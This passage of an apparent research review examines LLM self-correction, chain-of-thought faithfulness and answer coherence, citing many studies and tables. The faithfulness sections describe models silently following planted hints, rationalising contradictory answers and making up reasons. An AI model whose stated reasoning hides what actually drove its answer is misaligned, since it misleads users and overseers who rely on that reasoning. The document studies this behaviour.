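The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, concluded that models could correct themselves when they had reliable outside feedback, but that prompting alone had worked only on tasks unusually well suited to it. According to Stav and colleagues' summary, the survey also argued that earlier papers had overstated their results through impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons.

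In the same year, Gladys Tyen and colleagues reported that models couldn't reliably find a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once they knew where it was. As Zhou explains, their dataset marks only the first logical error in each chain, because later errors usually follow from it. Both papers describe models from before reasoning models became common, so they are better evidence about what feedback needs to contain than about what current models can do.

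Sometimes the problem itself supplies a reliable test, as in the satisfiability problems that Stav and colleagues used, where a model can check each clause. They also tested the 23 kinds of puzzle described earlier and a set of expert-level multiple-choice exam questions. Their counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 give these rates:

| Task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability problems | 74% | 0% |
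| Puzzles with open answers | 14% | 24% |
| Multiple-choice puzzles | 20% | 38% |
| Expert exam questions | 12% | 77% |

On the exam, Haiku kept only 5 of its 22 right answers, as if it were guessing again. Its score still rose by 2.5 points, because it had many more wrong answers to change than right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on the exam, changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. The models had to write a separate critique before revising their answers to the puzzles and the exam, but not to the satisfiability problems. The critique didn't make up for the lack of a test. The exam was also much harder, which probably explains part of the difference.

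These results suggest that the source of a check matters less than whether the check can go wrong in the same way as the answer. A model that made a bad guess while searching for a solution can still notice that a clause is false, but one that misremembers a fact is likely to misremember it again during the review.

Even a reliable verdict isn't always enough for a model to correct itself. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on maths, logic and common-sense questions. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it its faulty reasoning and the right answer, and asked it to write a hint that didn't give the answer away. The model then used the hint to try again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. Many hints were too general or contained logical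 mistakes.

Gains were smaller when the hints were longer. In long hints, the models tended to repeat themselves, add irrelevant statements or invent a continuation of the problem. Hard questions might produce both long hints and wrong answers, so Igitkhanian and Arakelyan compared 100 examples of similar difficulty by hand. The long hints still did worse.

They argue that a model that can't correct itself when given the right answer is unlikely to do so without it. The experiment doesn't fully support this claim. On the second attempt, the models saw neither the answer nor their earlier working, only a hint they had written after learning the answer, and writing a good hint is a different skill from fixing a mistake. But other parts of the design made improvement more likely. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so they couldn't spoil a right answer, and an ordinary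 second attempt would have fixed some of the errors. The hints themselves may therefore have helped even less than the 4.4-point gain suggests.

Zhou's experiment with fixed-format reflection shows another way a model can fail to use correct feedback. An evaluator with access to the right answers told the model when it had failed. The model then had to choose one of five causes: it had looked in the wrong passage, failed to connect two passages, made up a fact, drawn a bad inference or formatted its answer badly. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses, it chose bad formatting. For 58 questions, it gave the same diagnosis after every failed attempt until it ran out of tries.

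In one case, the model twice gave formatting as the cause of its error before it identified that it had been reading the wrong passage. It then answered correctly. Zhou suggests that the strict format used up effort the model needed for the question itself. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how strictly the evaluator matched the wording of answers, so some of the formatting diagnoses may have been correct. The difference in accuracy between the fixed format and free text was also not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). Still, all but four of the diagnoses gave the same cause, so they did little to locate the model's errors.

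### Tests and proof checkers

A failed software test often shows that a program is wrong and where the error is. Suppose a model writes a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. The program fails a test with the year 1900 because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and the failure points to this missing rule. But the same program passes tests with 2023 and 2024, so passing a few tests doesn't show that it is right. If the model writes its own tests, as in the programming part of Reflexion, it may leave out 1900 for the same reason that it left out the rule.

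A proof checker can verify that a claim holds in every case. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The computer applies fixed rules, so a proof with an invalid step doesn't compile, however fluent the explanation. Trained verifiers such as DeepSeek's can check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, but they are language models and can make mistakes.

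A large release of AI mathematics shows what an outside check adds. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

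*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean, notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a written proof, whereas in Lean the next step would normally fail. The model evidently missed the error in its own reasoning, and the error affected three papers.

Three withdrawals don't mean the model was bad at checking its own work. They are less than 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, and Xena mentioned no others five weeks later. Long reasoning seems to have produced very few errors that anyone has found so far. In mathematics, though, one error can invalidate a paper and others that depend on it, so a check that catches the last few errors is still valuable.

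Lean checks only the statement it receives, so somebody has to make sure that it is the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to let *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, but in Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The resulting statement compiles, but it is false and so can't be proved. It is harder to notice when someone accidentally writes a statement weaker than the theorem, because its proof can compile without establishing the theorem.

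For some theorems, comparing the two statements takes a lot of work. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code just to state in Lean, because Lean's main library doesn't yet contain all the necessary definitions. Running the check can be difficult too. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code were too much for the author's computer, but the code compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that made its checks less than fully reliable.

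Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though Xena points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of the papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary, so Lean hasn't checked the argument for the full conjecture.

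## Whether the written reasoning is what produces the answer

A model can correct an answer by correcting its reasoning only if the answer depends on that reasoning. Suppose the third step of a model's written reasoning contradicts the first. Removing the contradiction may change the answer if the model used those steps to reach it, but not if the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote.

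The three views therefore predict different results when researchers interfere with the text.

| What happens to the text | If writing exposes mistakes | If the text mostly defends a first answer | If correction needs an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers cut it short | The answer often changes | The answer rarely changes | The answer often changes |
| Researchers insert a mistake | The model notices and recovers | The answer stays the same anyway | The mistake carries through to the answer |
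| It conflicts with something else the model wrote | The model revises its answer | The model explains the conflict away | The model revises only if something outside points to the conflict |

When researchers plant a mistake in a model's written reasoning and its answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it, so they also have to look at what it writes next.

### Cutting the reasoning short

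Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took a chat model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut it off after each sentence, and had the model answer immediately from what was left. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model hardly needed written reasoning for the science questions, since it got 96% of the easiest set right with or without it.

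They also had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, then let the first model continue. In one problem, the final answer clearly followed the altered text. The problem states that 30% of a fictional population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

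Reasoning models show a similar split between types of question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning. They used a small classifier that read the model's internal activations, a prompt that forced an immediate answer, and another model that read only the text so far. On questions that mostly test recall, the classifier and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the answer could be predicted from the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The contrast between the two types of question was sharp for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS.

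Backtracking appeared almost only in responses where the classifier also recorded a large shift, so it seems to reflect real uncertainty. But the two didn't reliably happen at the same point in the text.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found no early sign of the final answer in a version of R1 with 7 billion weights. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, a classifier predicted the final answer 29.4% of the time, against 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. This is weak evidence because one of the experiment's controls failed, but it fits what Boppana and colleagues saw in smaller models, where the answer could be predicted only late in the reasoning.

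In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and recorded how confident the model was in its answer at that point. They left out questions that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and then stayed high. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. Before the boundary, the models sometimes settled on a different answer and then dropped it.

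The researchers then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems by up to 5 and made the model answer immediately. It kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of those after the boundary. When they changed half the numbers, the figures fell to 27% and 72%.

So the answer depended heavily on the earlier text. Scalena and colleagues go a bit too far in concluding that the later text, including the model's rechecking, has little or no effect, because changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers. They also placed the boundary where the model settled on an answer, so a recheck that overturned an answer would probably have moved the boundary later.

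### Recovering from a disturbance

In that experiment, the model had no chance to repair the damage before it answered. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found that reasoning models usually do repair it when they can continue. They took correct reasoning from nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, stopped it at one of five points, changed the latest step and let the same model continue from there eight times. Some changes were errors, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others were irrelevant, such as random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the beginning of reasoning about another topic. The two harmless changes were a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of everything written so far.

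Von Recum and colleagues counted a recovery when at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. On 600 competition maths problems, most models recovered nearly every time. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

The models seem to have responded to the changes. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after a wrong or irrelevant insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. After an inserted Wikipedia paragraph about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it.

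The paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although it kept the meaning. It removed most expressions of doubt, leaving them in about 7% of sentences. The models then continued in the same confident style and often finished early. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that paraphrasing made little difference, but their model's reasoning was only about four sentences long and probably contained few expressions of doubt.

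Recovery also took extra text, especially after irrelevant insertions.

| Change in length of reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −37% | −62% | −44% |
| Correct step by another model | +14% | +1% | +8% |
| Wrong step | +32% | +10% | +16% |
| Invented fact | +66% | +15% | +18% |
| Random characters | +111% | +6% | +6% |
| Unrelated reasoning | +146% | +22% | +35% |
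| Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +54% | +167% |

Recovery depended more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had started it. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time from the smallest model's disturbed reasoning, while the smallest model recovered 67% of the time from QwQ-32B's, about the same as from its own.

Reasoning models are also better than earlier models at locating mistakes. In Tyen and colleagues' dataset, GPT-4 found the first error in 44% of arithmetic solutions and 41% of logical deductions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it in 91% and 83%.

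This evidence supports the view that writing exposes mistakes, but it probably overstates how well models recover from their own, because every model had already solved every problem and another model had written the wrong steps. Wu et al. and Tsui both found that models catch planted mistakes much more often than their own.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) studied the models' own mistakes in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They cut finished attempts three quarters of the way through and had the model write the rest again. On difficult science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its original answer 66% of the time when that answer was right and 22% when it was wrong. On AIME 2025, the figures were 96% and 62%. All five models they tested repeated right answers more often than wrong ones. A model heading for a wrong answer can therefore often still reach a different one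 late in its reasoning, though the new answer may be wrong too.

### Influences the text leaves out

Even if an answer depends on the written reasoning, something the reasoning never mentions may also have influenced it. Researchers test for this by planting a hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using cues such as an answer from a supposed expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models and found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

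Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. When a model switched to that option, a judge model checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 70% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 75%, nearly double Chen and colleagues' figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A different method of judging the same responses gave 83% overall, so the exact rates are uncertain.

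One hint, especially relevant to self-review, was a statement in the prompt that the model had chosen a certain option in an earlier conversation. When models switched to that option, they acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in their reasoning only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the written hints. But models followed this hint in only about one answer in nine, so some of the switches may have happened by chance, and the models would then have had no reason to mention the hint.

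Readers who see only the final reply learn even less. The reasoning mentioned the hints 87.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the replies, by a rough keyword count.

### Yes to both questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is bigger than X. The questions contained no hints. Some models regularly answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

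For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no, as it did in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of those responses, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

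The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions about places, books, films and people. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that kind of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and it did worse on the question whose right answer went against that lean.

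| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no chat training) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
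| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although a higher limit on reasoning length worked slightly worse than a lower one. With the higher limit, the model was less likely to decline to answer for lack of information, and it sometimes made up reasons to answer yes or no.

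The lowest rates may be due to ambiguous questions. The researchers filtered these out, but one of them checked a sample by hand and still judged about 2% of pairs ambiguous, which is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for many of these models. Ambiguity explains the higher rates less well. When the researchers compared only places at nearly the same longitude or latitude, 9.06% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were still unfaithful, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none. Giving models the option of answering "N/A" lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate only from 13.49% to 12.81%.

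Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards an answer first and then find reasons for it. In typical models, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only a change of facts, such as two release dates for the same film, which might happen because the wording of a question affects which date a model recalls. In about 18% of pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain. In Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier could predict much of the lean towards yes or no from the model's activations before the model began to reason. The researchers didn't alter those activations to see whether the answers changed, so they haven't shown that the early lean causes the later answer.

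These contradictions are hard to catch through self-review because each response usually looks consistent by itself. To notice the conflict, a model would need to see both answers, as the people in Sommer and Lombrozo's experiments did.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found correct answers with invalid reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, had to find every *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, then claimed that a "careful examination" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its answer, *n* = 1, was right, but in a new conversation the same model judged that step invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that rewarding right answers in training doesn't rule out such steps.

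### Doubts that don't change the answer

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) studied models that noticed a problem and sometimes carried on regardless. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, an analyst supported an unusual figure with an impossible statistic: a 95% confidence interval just 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. A real interval would be roughly 3.5 to 4 points wide. The researchers measured how far this source pulled the model's estimate away from the others:

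reliance = (model's estimate − average of other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of other sources)

In one case, the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval seemed unrealistically precise, but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight and estimated 52–55%, a reliance of about 0.86. Averaged over many trials, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

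When shown only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, all six models found the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models with readable reasoning questioned the claim only 12–29% of the time, and they still endorsed the analyst in 48–77% of those cases. The misplaced trust was there before reasoning began, since Qwen 32B treated impossible statistics much like valid ones when made to answer without reasoning, and turning reasoning on didn't correct this.

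A checklist of the exact statistical checks to make lowered Opus's reliance on the impossible statistics to 0.28 and on valid ones to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism because both fell. But Opus's reliance fell more for the impossible statistics, as it should have, and GPT-5.4's fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. The three smaller models relied on the impossible statistics about as much as before or more, though the checklist raised their reliance on valid ones by a larger amount. For some models, then, specific instructions from outside can make a doubt affect the answer, which partly supports the third view.

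Models' moral explanations can also be hard to connect to their choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas and used judge models to sort the explanations into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' explanations, compared with about 20% of people's, and the models' explanations varied little between dilemmas. Most models' reasons broadly matched their choices, but a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices the researchers considered lower-stage.

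The uniform style suggests that the models have learned a way of talking about morality that they use regardless of the dilemma. The mismatch is weaker evidence that the reasons played no part in the choice, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices.

### How people explain their choices

People also give sincere explanations that leave out what influenced them, which is often called confabulation. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Similarly, the models' written reasoning in Arcuschin and colleagues' study left out their lean towards yes or no.

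The appearance of rigour can fool people too. Pradhan and Goley cite experiments in which a meaningless equation made research seem better to non-experts, and irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more convincing.

But the shoppers explained their choice after making it, so the explanation couldn't have affected it. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the text can change the answer even when the model already favors one, and it often does on problems that need several steps.

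## Whether reasoning makes a model's answers agree with one another

When a model answers two questions in separate conversations, it can't refer to one answer while writing the other. Reasoning can make such answers agree only if it leads the model to the same facts and priorities each time. If both answers are in the same context, the model can compare them. Most coherence tests use separate conversations, where agreement is harder to achieve.

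### Three kinds of coherence

Tests of logical coherence check whether a model's answers contradict one another. Examples include the questions about whales and hair, and the comparisons asked in both orders, to which some models answered yes each time.

The simplest test of probabilistic coherence is whether the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The forecaster would then pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1.00 if it rains, and 0.50 for a bet that returns 1.00 if it stays dry. Exactly one bet pays out, so buying both for 1.10 loses 0.10 whatever the weather. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the forecaster loses money by selling both bets too cheaply. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted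 that language models would be vulnerable to Dutch books, and found that ChatGPT was, because it failed to recognise that some differently worded sentences meant the same thing.

One test of preferential coherence, or a stable order of preference, is to improve a preferred option and check whether it is still preferred. Suppose someone prefers a used car to a holiday, and prefers the same car in better condition to the car as it is. If they then choose the holiday over the better car, their preferences are circular.

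A forecaster can pass these tests without knowing anything about the questions. For example, one who gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance always passes the test that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 100%.

### Improving an option

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this finding more strictly in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements from the earlier study about possible states of the world, on subjects such as personal finances, US politics and human well-being. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each statement, which together with the original made a ladder of seven. The versions in a ladder were supposed to differ in only one property, such as the quality of a generator. The researchers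 then had GPT-5.5 check 146 ladders, and kept the 100 that it ordered correctly and in which it found no strong evidence that anything else changed.

They compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 other statements. For each pair, they asked the model 20 times which state of the world it would prefer, swapping the order of the options in half of the trials. That made 420,000 questions per model. Each ladder and comparison statement produced a curve of seven win rates, from the worst version to the best. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if it never falls.

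| Win rates, from the worst version to the best | Result |
|---|---|
| 5%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 80%, 95% | Passes |
| 5%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 40%, 80%, 95% | Fails, because the fifth version wins less often than the fourth |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | Passes, although no improvement made any difference |

These curves are only illustrations, but the flat one matters when interpreting Ajayi and colleagues' results. They tested six models with reasoning off and on, and also counted how many curves had a statistically significant rising trend.

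| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off → on | Curves with a rising trend, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

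Reasoning made answers much more coherent in all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The smallest size with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle size did best both with and without reasoning, so coherence didn't simply grow with scale. Reasoning helped Opus and Nemotron only slightly, and it made GLM-4.5 worse by almost nine points.

With reasoning, the share of curves with a rising trend fell in every model, probably because the models' preferences became more decisive rather than less orderly. A model that always rejects a ladder statement, however good the version, produces a flat curve like the one in the table, which passes the main test but has no trend. Opus 4.6 fits this explanation well, with the highest pass rate, the fewest significant trends and average win rates that hardly changed from one step to the next.

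Flat curves can't account for the whole gain in GPT-5.4-Nano. Without reasoning, only 25.3% of its curves never fell, so at most 25.3% could have both risen significantly and never fallen. With reasoning, 58.2% never fell and 76.8% rose significantly, so at least 35% must have done both. For the two larger sizes, the same calculation doesn't rule out that flat curves account for the whole gain.

### How much of the gain could be less noise

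A perfectly coherent model can fail this test by chance. Suppose it would choose one version of a statement 50% of the time and the next better version 55% of the time. In 20 independent trials of each, it would choose the better version less often about 32% of the time. If the true rates were 95% and 99%, that would happen about 7% of the time. A model that becomes more decisive will therefore pass more often, even if the order of its preferences doesn't change.

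The noise was probably smaller than this, because the researchers set the models to always pick their most likely output. They also report that most individual win rates were close to 0 or 1. But a curve has six steps, and one small dip makes it fail. If each step went in the right direction 80% of the time, independently of the others, 26% of curves would pass. At 91%, 57% would pass. Nano's large gain could therefore come from a fairly modest improvement at each step. On average, a curve that only rises or only falls accounted for about 93% of the variation in the win rates, so the typical failure was probably a small dip. Ajayi and colleagues describe a resampling test that could separate chance dips from real ones, but report no results from it.

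They argue that the failures weren't noise because they were concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species never fell (four ladders), compared with 43% for religion (one ladder) and 39% for personal freedom (three ladders). These are too few ladders to support a strong conclusion. Noise would also vary by subject if the models were closer to indifferent about some subjects than others.

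The comparison between reasoning on and off has other problems. The reasoning prompt told the model to take its time, while the other prompt told it to reply with a single letter. The GPT-5.4 models could also output at most 150 or 200 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. The win rates excluded replies with no readable answer, so this limit may have removed some of the comparisons that needed the most thought. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a little reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' choices more orderly, but it doesn't show how much of the change was in their preferences.

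### Consistency within one moral theory

A model can state a moral principle in one answer and break it in the next. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models stay consistent within one ethical theory. They wrote four scenarios and asked about each in three ways that fitted the same theory. In one scenario, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. The researchers used another model to help translate the answers into formal logic, then checked each pair of answers for conflicts.

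The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, comes from the dementia scenario with prompts based on moral duties, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under these prompts, and 7 of 36 conflicted under prompts based on the theory that the best action is the one with the best consequences.

Even these lower rates may be too high. In one pair of answers, Llama-3.1-8B wrote first that the right choice depended on motives and consequences, and then that it depended on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term consequences. The researchers counted this as a conflict because one answer describes what the decision depends on and the other describes an obligation, but most readers would probably see two versions of the same view.

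The prompts also differed in the facts they gave, not only in wording. In one question about a library budget, funding small rural branches would do the most good, while in another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. Someone who cares only about consequences could therefore consistently approve of the funding in one case and not in the other.

One of the study's three models, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model, but the study didn't test any model both with and without reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B had 5 conflicts in 24 pairs, compared with 3 for Mistral-7B and 8 for Llama. There are too few pairs to tell whether reasoning made a difference.

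### Probabilities and forecasts

Forecasts are easier to test because conflicts between them can be calculated. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models thousands of sets of related questions about future events, each question separately. They used ten checks, including whether the chances given to A and not-A add up to 100%, and measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A set failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed the check on A and not-A for 58% of the question pairs based on prediction markets and 52% of those based on news articles.

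Current models do much better on simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that when seven recent models gave separate chances to each of a set of exclusive possibilities, the typical total was within 0.02 of 1. They had more trouble when they had to combine several judgements. In one question, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and a source can be careful or careless. The chance of closure has to satisfy

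P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

where "careful" and "careless" describe one particular source. With the correct numbers, that is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each quantity in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The gap is in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the chance is near 50%.

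Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from real inconsistency. A gap that changes sign with the wording is mostly noise, whereas one that stays on the same side of zero means the model's judgements conflict.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persisted across wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
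| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap uses a smaller set of questions and gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap, as it does for DeepSeek. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap and about the same amount of noise, but Gemini's persistent gap is more than twice as large as GLM's. Repeated sampling would reduce the noise but wouldn't remove the persistent gap.

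The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, but they also differ from the other models in many ways. A better test is to compare different wordings of the same question within each model. None of the seven models gave more or less coherent answers when the wording led it to write more reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that somewhat longer reasoning doesn't improve coherence, but it doesn't show what would happen with no reasoning.

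A model can answer each part of a problem correctly and still contradict those answers when it solves the whole problem, as DeepSeek did in one example. A laboratory charged some batteries slowly and others quickly. It used slow charging mostly on batteries from an older production line, which held up better under slow charging than the others did. DeepSeek had to estimate what percentage of the batteries would keep most of their capacity if the laboratory charged all of them slowly. It answered 67.35%, the rate among the batteries that the laboratory had charged slowly. But in other conversations it had correctly given the share of batteries from each line and how well each line's batteries held up, which together imply 60.5%.

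A larger gap usually went with a larger error, so someone could use the gap to find unreliable answers without knowing the right ones. But replacing a model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers didn't reliably help. The implied answer was closer to the truth on only 39% to 49% of questions, depending on the model.

How a researcher obtains a model's probabilities also affects the result. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) switched off reasoning in Qwen3.8-27B and asked whether a label applied to a text and whether it didn't. When they used the probability that the model's next token would be "yes", the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.293. For one label, the average probability was 0.11 that it applied and 0.42 that it didn't. When they asked the model to write its probabilities as numbers, the average difference fell to 0.122.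 It was only 0.064 for Jev, a model built to return a probability instead of text, so a model can be fairly coherent on this test without writing any reasoning. But when Jev judged three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, when they should total at most 1.

Neither Potash nor Li and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning on and off, so the improvement since o1-mini could come from better reasoning, other changes in training or easier questions. Models still give incoherent answers. Andrews and Sarkar (*Dutch Books for Language Models*, 2026) asked models to forecast events based on stock returns, then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make this profit about ten times as large.

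### When repeated answers agree and are wrong

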